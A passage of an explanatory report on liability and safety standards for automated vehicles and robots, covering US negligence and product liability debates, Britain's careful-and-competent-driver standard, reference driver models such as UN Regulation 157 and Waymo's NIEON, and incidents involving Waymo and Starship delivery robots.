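The proposal also covers cars that hand control back to a person. For a set period after the handover, the person could not legally share the blame for a crash. If the period were ten seconds and the car asked for help two seconds before a crash, the manufacturer couldn't blame the person for reacting too slowly. Koopman warns that without such rules the person can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure.

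McGee's case would still be hard under these rules. He was pressing the accelerator, so a court would have to decide whether he or the software was driving. It could also ask whether the car should have detected that he wasn't looking, which is again a question about the design of the driver monitoring.

### Strict liability, product liability and the best available machine

Some scholars would compensate crash victims without asking who was at fault. In 2019, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed that once highly automated vehicles are common enough, their manufacturers should compensate everyone injured in crashes arising from the vehicles' operation, somewhat as employers pay for injuries at work. The cyclist would need to prove only the injury and the car's involvement. This system would be cheap to run and would compensate people hurt in crashes that no reasonable driver could have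 avoided. It could also make a manufacturer pay when a drunk driver rammed a perfectly driven automated car, although the manufacturer might be able to recover the money from someone else.

Strict liability would also remove the court's reason to say how a car should drive. A manufacturer would pay for injuries caused by rolling stops whether or not the stops were careless, and it might decide that passengers valued the time saved more than the injuries cost. Rolling stops could still be illegal under the traffic code, but for liability purposes they would be an expense to the manufacturer.

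Others would rely on product liability alone. A German government ethics commission took that position in 2017, and Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* treats product liability as the natural framework, noting that computers already control some safety systems in ordinary cars. Product liability fits automated driving better than negligence does in one respect, because a bad decision in the software may repeat across thousands of cars. A lawsuit about the design can expose that wider problem, while a negligence case might only establish that one car ran a red light. Bryant Walker Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving & Product Liability*, estimated that the costs to manufacturers would be "large—but not extraordinarily so". But product liability doesn't help people whose damages would be too small to pay for the expert witnesses.

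Courts could follow Koopman and Widen, who would keep product liability for defects and use negligence for everyday crashes. This seems better than putting every claim through the more expensive product liability process.

A harder disagreement is over whether a human is the right benchmark for a machine that can detect people in the dark. Marchant and Bazzi illustrate the problem with the Uber crash, in which Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across an unlit stretch of road at night. They write that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car's sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the impact, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking.

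Federal investigators reported that the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour, which puts it about 115 metres away at that point. With the same reaction time and braking as the cars in the earlier speeding example, it would have stopped in about 36 metres. Uber would easily fail a standard based on what the technology could achieve, but it might meet one based on a careful human driver if Marchant and Bazzi are right about what a human could have seen. Tempe police later concluded that Uber's safety driver, who had been watching a video, could have avoided the crash by watching the road, so avoiding it may not have required superhuman care.

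Such cases will happen, though, and the higher standard is appealing because braking for a pedestrian adds only a tiny burden once a company has paid for sensors that can see her at 115 metres. Skadden, a defence firm, writes in *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019) that each accident may raise the question of whether reasonable care or the state of the art required the company to anticipate and avoid it. Either test can set a higher standard for a good machine than for a person.

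Marchant and Bazzi worry that because an automated car can avoid more collisions than a person can, a lawyer can argue after almost any crash that the car should have avoided that one too. A manufacturer could then face lawsuits over collisions that someone else started. Holding the car to the standard of a human driver is more predictable, but it lets a company ignore what its sensors detect whenever a person would have missed it. A sensible compromise would treat human care as the minimum under negligence, and use product liability when the manufacturer could have made the car safer at little cost.

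### One bad act in a good record

Manufacturers can make the more ambitious argument that if automated cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, perhaps courts should not hold manufacturers liable for an occasional bad mistake. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, developed a careful version of this argument in 2017. He proposed, roughly, that testing should settle whether the software is reasonably safe, and that a system at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles should satisfy the manufacturer's design duty. The manufacturer would still have to warn people about the remaining risk.

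Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, reply that the law doesn't treat people this way. A surgeon who has saved a thousand lives doesn't get "a coupon for one free homicide", and forty years of perfect driving don't excuse someone who runs a red light while drunk. A good record may reduce the punishment, but it doesn't determine whether the person was at fault on that occasion.

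They also imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, where every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The company could prevent those deaths by making its cars stop, but a defence based on the overall reduction would remove much of its financial reason to do so.

One response is that software differs from people. A drunk driver could have had his good record without the bad night, but a car's mistakes may come from the same behavior that prevents other crashes. For example, if a manufacturer makes its cars quicker to brake for anything that might be a pedestrian, they might hit ten fewer pedestrians a year. But they might also brake for shadows more often, causing cars behind to run into them three more times. A court that looks only at one of those three crashes may tell the company to undo a change that prevented seven crashes a year overall.

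This is a serious argument, but it supports a narrower defence. The company should be allowed to show that avoiding this crash would have caused more harm elsewhere, and the alternative-design test already permits that. This defence would rarely excuse running a red light or a stop sign, because a car can usually obey them without becoming more dangerous elsewhere. The company also needs evidence about the particular trade-off, which its overall crash rate doesn't provide.

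Marchant and Bazzi reply that liability costs might give manufacturers an incentive to delay or withdraw cars that would have saved lives. Today millions of drivers and their insurers bear the cost of most crashes. If software takes over the driving, much of that cost would shift to a few manufacturers, whose bills may rise even as injuries fall.

Some invented figures show when this would happen. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year and their insurers pay $100,000 for each, or $100 million. Automated cars would injure 200. At the same price per injury, the manufacturer would pay $20 million, where it used to pay almost nothing. But the city's drivers would no longer need $100 million of cover, so the manufacturer could add the $20 million to the price of its cars or rides and leave everyone better off. The advantage disappears only if each injury costs the manufacturer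 at least five times what it cost the insurers.

Ordinary compensation therefore shouldn't keep much safer cars off the road, although punitive damages could. In *Benavides*, punitive damages multiplied the amount Tesla owed by nearly six. Marchant and Bazzi expect juries to be especially harsh on automated vehicles. If they are right, limiting punitive damages is a better remedy than refusing to compensate victims, because a good safety record is relevant to whether a company deserves punishment but much less relevant to who should pay for an injury.

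The defence also needs a driving record long enough to rely on. A rough calculation by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that a car would need more than 700,000 miles of representative driving to show with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than conventional cars. Showing a lower death rate would take far more driving. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles, so even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive some 220 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A software update can change how the fleet drives long before it reaches that distance.

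### What the customer wanted

No reported decision appears to have accepted customer preference, such as high passenger ratings for rolling stops, as a defence for how an automated vehicle drove. A company could still tell a jury about such ratings.

Customers' wishes have a smaller role in product liability. A widely used list of factors, which the law professor John Wade published in 1973, includes how useful and desirable a product is to its user. A jury could therefore count a smoother or quicker ride as a benefit of the design and weigh it against the injuries.

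Courts have come closer to the question in cases about optional safety equipment. Trial Magazine describes a Minnesota Supreme Court case about a dockboard, a ramp between a loading dock and a truck. The manufacturer had offered a safety device that the buyer didn't take, and argued that this ended its responsibility. The court held that a manufacturer "may not delegate its duty to design a reasonably safe product". The cost of making the device standard was one factor for the jury to weigh, not a complete defence.

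New York has been more receptive. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing school bus hit a driver who worked for the bus company. The company had declined to buy backup alarms because the noise would have bothered people living near its yard. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the missing alarm. The court reasoned that the company knew the product well and knew the alarm was available, that the bus was not unreasonably dangerous without it in some normal uses, and that the company could weigh the risks of its own operation.

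A carmaker might try to extend that reasoning to an owner who picks an aggressive driving mode, but it would have trouble with the last condition. The bus company knew its yard and could tell its drivers how to reverse there, while a car owner uses public roads among people who had no part in the choice. An owner who selects "Hurry" knows roughly how much time it saves, but Tesla is much better placed to know how many extra crashes it causes.

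## Britain's careful and competent driver

American courts decide after a crash what the driver should have done, whereas Britain has set its standard for automated vehicles in advance. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must check a vehicle before authorising it to drive itself, and the principles it applies must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

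The phrase "careful and competent driver" comes from British criminal law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below it. Civil courts are about as strict. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner on her third lesson to the standard of an experienced driver. Neither test depends on the driver's own ability.

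### Safely and legally

To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" with nobody watching the road. Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it meets an "acceptably safe standard", which the transport secretary judges with particular regard to a published statement of safety principles. It travels legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, roughly anything that would be an offence if a person were driving. The transport secretary judges both safety and legality for particular places and conditions, so the same car could pass on motorways and fail in city centres.

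A car must meet both requirements, so doing well on one doesn't make up for failing the other. A car designed to roll through stop signs might go years without hurting anyone, but it would fail the second requirement because it would break the law every day. A car that obeys every sign but never slows down for children would fail the first. Both cars would fail even if passengers rated them highly.

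The legal requirement leaves some room for error, since no company can promise its software will never misread a sign. But once a vehicle is on the road, the transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation after a single infraction, without the company's consent. The power is discretionary, so a trivial infraction needn't have any consequence. Unlike negligence per se, the power doesn't require an injury.

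Each authorised vehicle must have a company that takes general responsibility for keeping it up to standard. If the car is designed to hand control back to a person, it must give that person enough time to prepare, and it must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. These rules address part of the problem that led Koopman and Widen to propose their Computer Driver.

The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles is in force, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first one. Revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. Ministers can therefore change the details fairly easily, but the Act fixes the principles' two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with them than without them.

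### Stricter than the average driver

The average driver's crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or reading a text message. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 in every 100 drivers are careful and have one crash each per million miles, while the other five have 20 each. If they all drive the same distance, the average is 1.95 crashes per million miles. A car that matched the average would crash almost twice as often as a careful driver.

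The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, considered three standards. A vehicle could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much. When the government later proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

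The Act allows ministers to set a higher safety standard than that of careful and competent drivers, but the government proposed not to in its June 2026 consultation. It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the emerging international rules would delay vehicles that could prevent injuries.

The government summarised 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Some respondents objected that matching a careful human was unambitious for a machine that can't get distracted, and that it meant accepting the present number of deaths. Others doubted that the public would tolerate a machine that was only as safe as a good driver.

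The responses included a suggestion that automated vehicles should beat the 1.6 seconds that courts consider a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive a hazard and respond. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 21 metres in 1.6 seconds. If its software can start braking in half a second, it covers less than 7 metres. A standard of equivalence might let the manufacturer use up the other 14 metres by having the car drive faster or follow more closely. The government's answer is that equivalence is a minimum, but a minimum gives a company no reason to exceed it.

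The consultation also cites Waymo's American safety record. This is good evidence that one company's cars are safer than the average driver, but it doesn't show how they compare with careful drivers, because the human crash rates used for comparison include all drivers.

### Ten draft principles

The government described careful and competent driving in terms of behaviour because most respondents to the call for evidence had done so. It found five themes in the responses, drafted one or more principles for each, and then added two that apply only to automated vehicles. The grouping below is approximate because the consultation doesn't assign every principle to a theme.

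| Theme | Draft principles |
|---|---|
| Obeying traffic rules | 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code |
| Vehicle control | 2. Stay in control at all times |
| Hazards | 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively |
| Road conditions | 4. Adapt to the road and the weather |
| Other road users | 5. Behave predictably; 6. Improve road safety for all; 7. Interact safely with everyone, particularly vulnerable people; 8. Interact safely with emergency services |
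| Automated vehicles only | 9. Drive autonomously only within the system's design limits; 10. Take account of the territory |

The sixth principle includes avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users, such as the road workers in Waymo's closed-lane incidents.

Under the tenth principle, if a company argues that its vehicle is safe by comparing it with human drivers or using data from them, those drivers must be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This largely prevents companies from using customary driving as the benchmark. By Tesla's figures, only 0.5% of people stop fully at stop signs, so a company comparing its car with human drivers at a stop sign would have to include only drivers like that 0.5%. The principle covers evidence of safety rather than training data, so a developer could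 still train on ordinary driving but couldn't use ordinary driving to show that the result was safe.

The government left out several suggestions. It thought the ability to drive without human monitoring was already implicit, and that other rules would deal better with cyber security and explaining the software's decisions. Of the respondents who gave a view on these exclusions, 61% agreed and 26% disagreed, mostly because they wanted a principle on cyber security, explainability or both. The government also left seatbelt checks, passenger wellbeing, software updates and cooperation with investigators to other parts of the scheme.

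It also rejected a numerical target, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has no large fleet of self-driving vehicles yet, so a company seeking authorisation couldn't collect enough data to show it had met one. Collision counts would also come too late, because the transport secretary has to decide whether to authorise the vehicles before they are in general use.

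The consultation closed on September 9. The government still has to lay a draft before Parliament, and both Houses have to approve it. In June the government expected the wider regulations to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### When a rule and safety conflict

The draft has no express rule for a car that can avoid harm only by breaking a traffic law. The first principle is to follow the law, including speed limits, road markings and temporary restrictions. The third includes taking "contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm". The draft doesn't rank either principle above the other, even though the Law Commissions had learned years earlier, by asking about speeding and mounting the pavement, how much people disagree.

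Exceptions in the traffic code itself resolve some conflicts. The Highway Code, for example, lets drivers cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle, or a cyclist doing 10 miles an hour or less, if the road ahead is clear.

The difficult cases are those where the law makes no exception. For example, a car might be able to avoid a child only by driving onto an empty pavement. The transport secretary must have regard to all ten principles and could reasonably decide that a vehicle that can do this is safer than one that can't. The Act allows a low risk of infractions, and an emergency swerve would be rare. If one happened, the government could investigate and leave the authorisation in place.

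This flexibility is probably enough for emergencies, and it is close to what the court did in *Tedla*. But a developer must decide in advance what its software may do in an emergency, and the draft offers little guidance on this. The developer could program the car never to mount the pavement, which is easy to defend on paper, and accept that the car will occasionally hit someone it could have avoided.

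### What 84 people made of the standard

Before drafting the principles, the government paid for research on what the public thought "careful and competent" meant. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports the results. Researchers ran six workshops with 84 people. Leicester, the smaller city of Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk each had one workshop for drivers and one for people who don't drive. Participants heard from an expert, looked at casualty figures, sorted example scenarios and discussed what evidence would convince them. They also filled in surveys before and after.

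| Survey answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and competent is a reasonable benchmark | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| It isn't a reasonable benchmark | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Most of the change came from people who had been unsure. Many had assumed the phrase meant something like average, and accepted it once they understood that it meant better than average. The researchers had shown them a graph that put careful and competent driving above average, so the rise in support partly reflects what participants were told. The result shows that people will accept the standard when someone explains it this way, but it doesn't show that the phrase conveys this meaning without an explanation. The sample was also small and not representative of the country.

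Participants disagreed about how many drivers already meet the standard. Most participants who drove thought the majority of drivers do. In Leicester, none of the non-drivers thought so, and they described impatient drivers and frequent crashes. In Stirling, one person said half of drivers are careful and competent, while others wanted the standard to match the top 5% of drivers.

There was more agreement about rules. Drivers in Leicester thought that completing a journey without incident wasn't enough if the driver broke rules along the way, which is roughly the approach of negligence per se. Rural participants disagreed more among themselves. Some non-drivers wanted no deviation at all from the Highway Code, but one suggestion from the same group was to allow breaking the law to avoid an accident. Some drivers worried that a car that rigidly followed every rule would frustrate the people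 behind it and provoke them into doing something dangerous.

When shown a road incident, participants also judged harshly. They rarely found enough mitigating circumstances and usually concluded that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. By then they knew the standard was meant to be high, but they also knew the incident had ended badly, so hindsight may have affected them as it affects jurors.

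When asked in the final survey which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 people chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety results. Only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver, although that is the legal standard. Many distrusted information from manufacturers.

The research influenced the draft but did not decide what the law requires. Participants described good driving as behaviour such as anticipating hazards, and the government cited this when it based the principles on behaviour. Some participants wanted a stricter standard and others wanted to replace "careful" with "safe", but the government adopted neither change. The workshops could not have lowered the minimum either, because Parliament had fixed it in 2024. By contrast, a target derived from rater preferences changes if enough raters change their minds about, for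 example, rolling stops.

### From a phrase to a number

Engineers can't test software against a phrase like "careful and competent driver", so one solution is to find real people who meet the description. According to the consultation, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on drivers good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Another solution is to build a computer model of an imaginary driver, called a reference driver model, and compare its response to a hazard with the vehicle's.

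The 2023 survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* interprets "careful" as noticing risks in good time, and "competent" as skill, which shows best in critical situations. It also warns that a driver can be too careful, and that a car built to match such a driver might make little progress.

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, contains the best-known examples. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways and similar roads. One of its models, based on Japanese research, is for cut-ins, where a car from the next lane moves in front of the automated car.

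The modelled driver does not react until the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, because cars normally wander that much. If a collision is less than two seconds away, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop.

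If an automated car is doing 60 kilometres an hour (37 mph) when a car doing 40 (25 mph) starts to cut in front of it, the gap between them closes at 5.6 metres per second.

| Stage | Duration | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk and starting to brake | 1.15 s | 6.4 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.2 s | 10.0 m |

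The modelled driver avoids the collision if the gap was more than 10 metres when the other car crossed the 0.375-metre threshold. The regulation's guidance therefore treats that collision as preventable, and the automated car should avoid it too. If the gap was 8 metres, the modelled driver crashes, and the automated car may be excused for doing the same.

The result depends on the assumed response time. With the 1.6 seconds from the British call for evidence, the driver would need 12.5 metres. If a car cuts in at 11 metres, only the driver with the shorter response time can therefore avoid a collision, yet both response times are plausible for a careful driver.

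The regulation also includes the fuzzy safety model, which rates danger from zero to one. It can brake gently as the danger rises, before there is an emergency, which is closer to what most people would call careful driving.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo tests its software against a model of a driver who is non-impaired with eyes on the conflict, which it calls NIEON. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

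Each test starts when another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. NIEON's response time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that something is wrong, whereas the UN model has a fixed threshold of 0.375 metres. Waymo fitted NIEON's response time to data on how people respond. NIEON responds sooner to a car that shoots out of a side street than to one whose failure to slow down becomes clear only gradually.

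Waymo then simulates the modelled driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. This gives the model an advantage over a person, who has to choose without knowing how each will turn out. Finally, Waymo compares collisions and the risk of serious injury for its own software and for NIEON. It groups the tests by type of conflict and by who else is involved, so that good results with cars don't offset poor results with cyclists. The software has to do about as well as NIEON or better in each group, though not in every test.

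NIEON is a demanding benchmark in one respect, because it models a driver who always watches the road, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

But the tests cover only what happens after somebody else has created the danger. They don't measure whether a more careful driver would have approached more slowly or left more room. Other Waymo tests may cover this, since the company describes collision avoidance as one method among many. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem is common in simulated testing, which is mostly about avoiding collisions and lacks a way to evaluate good driving as a whole.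 The paper proposes a framework that would also assess ordinary behaviour.

### Testing the models against people

*Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, compared the reference driver models in Regulation 157 with real drivers in dangerous situations. The models did not perform like the competent and careful drivers they were supposed to represent. This is a serious problem for the regulation, because an automated car could match the model without meeting the legal standard behind it.

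Part of the difficulty may be what triggers the modelled driver's response. The modelled driver ignores a car moving sideways until it has travelled 0.375 metres, which takes three-quarters of a second at half a metre per second. A real driver might notice the movement itself. In a separate analysis, Olleja and colleagues defined the start of a lane change by sideways speed as well as position, which could help future models respond at a more realistic moment.

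Real crashes are rare, so researchers sometimes test safety systems on recordings of ordinary driving, altered until the cars collide. Olleja found that these artificial crashes can be much milder than real ones, which makes estimates of a safety system's benefit inaccurate.

A newer model, from researchers at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, imitates people better. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) simulates a driver who constantly predicts what will happen next. The driver expects other people to obey traffic rules until there is evidence that they won't. As events depart from the prediction, surprise accumulates, and when it passes a threshold the driver makes a new plan. The simulated driver also has human limits, such as being unable to detect small differences in speed from far away and needing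 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in two situations, a car ahead braking suddenly and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further adjustment on a third situation, in which a car fails to give way at a junction. The model closely reproduced the human results, including when people responded and whether they braked or swerved. The third test is the most persuasive because a model with enough adjustable settings can often fit the data used to set it.

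Even a perfect model of how people avoid collisions would describe what drivers do, while the law is about what they ought to do. Somebody would have to decide which drivers to model and how alert they are. NIEON assumes a driver who keeps their eyes on the conflict. The British draft similarly excludes drivers who are impaired or distracted, but it also excludes those who break traffic rules.

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping. The UN has since developed a regulation for automated driving systems in general. In June, the British government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. It requires these systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", which is nearly the wording of the British Act. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Authorities will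 also examine how the manufacturer manages safety, whether its test methods are sound, and how it monitors its vehicles on the road. The manufacturer could include a comparison with a reference driver in its evidence, and would have to explain why its chosen model is fair.

### A child near a school in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries.

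Waymo defended its car by comparing it with a reference driver, a modeled human who is fully attentive. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), the company said the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. In Waymo's model, the human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour in the same situation, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*.

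If the model is right, the lower impact speed is a benefit, because an impact at 14 miles an hour involves more than five times the energy of one at 6. But both drivers in the comparison are going the same speed when the child appears, and a prudent driver might already have been going more slowly.

By a rough calculation, Waymo's advantage over the modelled human comes from braking about three-tenths of a second sooner. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier speeding example, slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour takes 3.6 metres, while slowing from 17 to 14 takes 1.3. A car travelling at 17 miles an hour covers the 2.3-metre difference in three-tenths of a second.

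If the Waymo took half a second to start braking, the child must have appeared about 7.4 metres ahead. On that assumption, the attentive human would take 0.8 seconds to start braking.

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 17 mph | 7.9 m | Hits the child at 6 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 10.2 m | Hits the child at 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 13 mph | 7.1 m | Stops in time |
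| Waymo | 16 mph | 7.2 m | Stops in time |

On these assumptions, a human driving 4 miles an hour slower would have done better than the Waymo, despite reacting later. The Waymo would also have done better at 16 miles an hour. The real distances may have been different, and a child who keeps running may be somewhere else by the time a slower car arrives. But slowing down slightly beforehand could plausibly have mattered as much as reacting faster.

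Olleja's thesis names the two skills involved. Crash avoidance is what a driver does once a collision is imminent, such as braking or swerving. Conflict avoidance is everything the driver does earlier to stay out of that situation. Waymo's comparison is evidence only of crash avoidance. A negligence case would cover both skills, and so would the third British principle, under which a car should predict hazards as well as respond to them.

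Waymo can reply that 17 miles an hour is already slow. California's usual limit near a school when children are present is 25, although local authorities can set a lower one. It can add that hindsight makes the danger look more obvious than it was, and that a car that crawled past every parked vehicle in a city would be useless. These points are fair for an ordinary street but weaker outside a school at drop-off time, when a careful driver expects children to run out from between parked cars. Whether such a driver would have been doing 13 or 17 is the sort of question a jury decides, and obeying the speed limit wouldn't settle it.

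NHTSA opened an investigation on January 28 into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians. It planned to examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The document opening the investigation contains the facts known at the time but no finding on whether the car was cautious enough.

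To answer that question with a reference driver, investigators would need one that chooses its speed before the child appears. Data on reaction times can't show what that speed would be. Investigators could instead record how fast drivers who meet the Dutch standard for trainee examiners pass a school at drop-off time, and start the simulation at that speed.

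## Delivery and household robots

Raters and courts can both start from the traffic code when they judge a car's driving. Statutes on pavement delivery robots run to only a page or two, and no code covers a robot carrying a pan across a kitchen. Negligence per se therefore settles much less in cases about these robots, and a jury has to decide more of the case on reasonable care alone. Developers also have fewer rules to check their ratings against. Raters who approve of a rolling stop contradict a written rule, but no rule specifies how close to a toddler a robot may carry boiling water.

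### A pedestrian that must give way

Many US states let "personal delivery devices", small robots that carry meals and parcels, use sidewalks. Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* gives them the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that they must yield to human pedestrians and must not "unreasonably interfere" with them or with traffic. West Virginia Code's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* and New Hampshire Statutes' *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* use almost the same words. Utah's version, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires robots to yield. Wisconsin Statutes' *Operating personal delivery device on sidewalk* (2023) explicitly includes the negligence standard, requiring the operator to ensure that the robot runs "with due care", obeys every signal and stays at or below 10 miles an hour.

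Other limits vary by state. Texas Statutes allow up to 10 miles an hour in pedestrian areas, where local authorities can set a lower limit, and up to 20 at the side of a road. Pennsylvania allows up to 12 miles an hour on the pavement and a weight of up to 550 pounds, compared with 120 pounds in Washington state, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*. A Pennsylvania robot is legally a pedestrian, but at those limits it has about 50 times the kinetic energy of a 175-pound person walking at 3 miles an hour.

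Due care will often require a robot to travel more slowly than its speed cap allows. Suppose someone steps out of a shop two metres ahead of a robot that takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 3 metres per second squared. At 4 miles an hour the robot stops in 1.4 metres, but at 10 it travels 2.2 metres before it starts to brake, far enough to hit the person.

The duty to yield protects people whom a rating scheme would probably leave out. A customer who rates a delivery knows whether the food was hot, but not how many people had to step aside for the robot. But a robot that stops to avoid a collision may still block someone's only way out of the road. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, said that a delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed while she was crossing a busy street in Pittsburgh, leaving her in the road as the lights changed.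 The ban on unreasonable interference covers that case, but applying it still requires a judgment about what is reasonable.

Custom causes the same problem here as at stop signs. Many pedestrians cross an empty road against a red light, which Wisconsin's rule on signals forbids, and a robot that learned from them would do it too.

### Two incidents with Starship's robots

At about 6 pm on October 26, 2026, a delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies entered a crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The transport company reported up to nine injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The company also alleged that the robot left before the police came. Starship replied that, according to its telemetry, the robot was at a safe spot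 beside the road for several minutes.

Starship blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and how the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, and it rerouted its robots while it investigated. Its explanation may be accurate, but bright advertisements are common in cities, and a careful person waits when they can't tell whether the light is red. A rater might have trouble judging this incident from the robot's camera, because the injured people were inside the bus. Wilkins (2026) blamed the robot in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, though a court would also look at how the bus driver reacted.

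An American lawsuit concerns a robot reversing, a manoeuvre that pedestrian rules barely cover. Trudy Perez, then 73, was working at an Arizona State University parking garage in 2023 when a Starship robot crossed in front of her. According to her complaint, described in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), the robot reversed and knocked her down as she walked behind it. According to the police report, it then drove away and reversed a second time. The officer noted a cut on her arm, and according to the lawsuit, doctors later found a spinal fracture.

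People on foot seldom walk backwards, so a pedestrian's duties offer little guidance on reversing. Perez claims that Starship failed to operate the robot safely. The ordinary argument would be that anyone who backs up should first check that the space is clear. Starship gave the police the robot's video, which may show whether the robot could have detected her. A lawyer quoted by KYMA said Arizona also requires remote human monitoring of each robot and at least $100,000 of insurance, which might cover only a small part of the costs of a permanent spinal injury. The court has not yet decided any of this. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reports that a cyclist in New Jersey plans a similar suit against Uber and a robot company.

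### Who owes what in a home

General-purpose home robots are only now going on sale. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the humanoid 1X NEO was due in American homes late in the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that human operators would steer it at first because it couldn't yet work fully on its own. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) cautioned that although the robot's hands can sense touch and control their force, chores also need reliable autonomy.

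No American court appears to have decided an injury claim over a delivery or household robot, so the analysis has to rely on general rules. An owner who uses a robot around other people owes them reasonable care, although states differ on what a householder owes a guest. If a company's employee is steering the robot remotely, the company is normally liable for that employee's carelessness. If software is steering, the injured person may have to bring an expensive claim over the product's design and warnings. Singh (2026), in *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?*, favours dividing responsibility among manufacturers, operators and regulators.

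Owners can accept a good deal of risk to themselves, but they can't accept it on behalf of other people. An owner may want the stair gate left open so the robot can work faster, but that would endanger a visiting friend's baby. The owner may like peanuts in the salad when a guest is allergic to them. A robot that leaves a bath running can flood the neighbours downstairs, who never agreed to have a robot in the building. If the robot injures the owner's own child, the manufacturer is the more likely defendant, because some states still limit a child's right to sue a parent for carelessness.

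Under American product safety law, a company generally doesn't need approval before selling a robot. If it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must report the defect to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall. In the European Union, a liability directive that covers products sold after December 9, 2026 expressly treats software as a product.

Technical standards set some numerical limits. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, and ISO/TS 15066 limits force and pressure for robots that share a workspace with people. The ISO/TS 15066 limits come from tests on adults, and a push that barely affects an adult can knock over a small child. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 2026) describes a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest. Meeting a standard is useful evidence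 of care, but a jury can still find that a home with children needed more.

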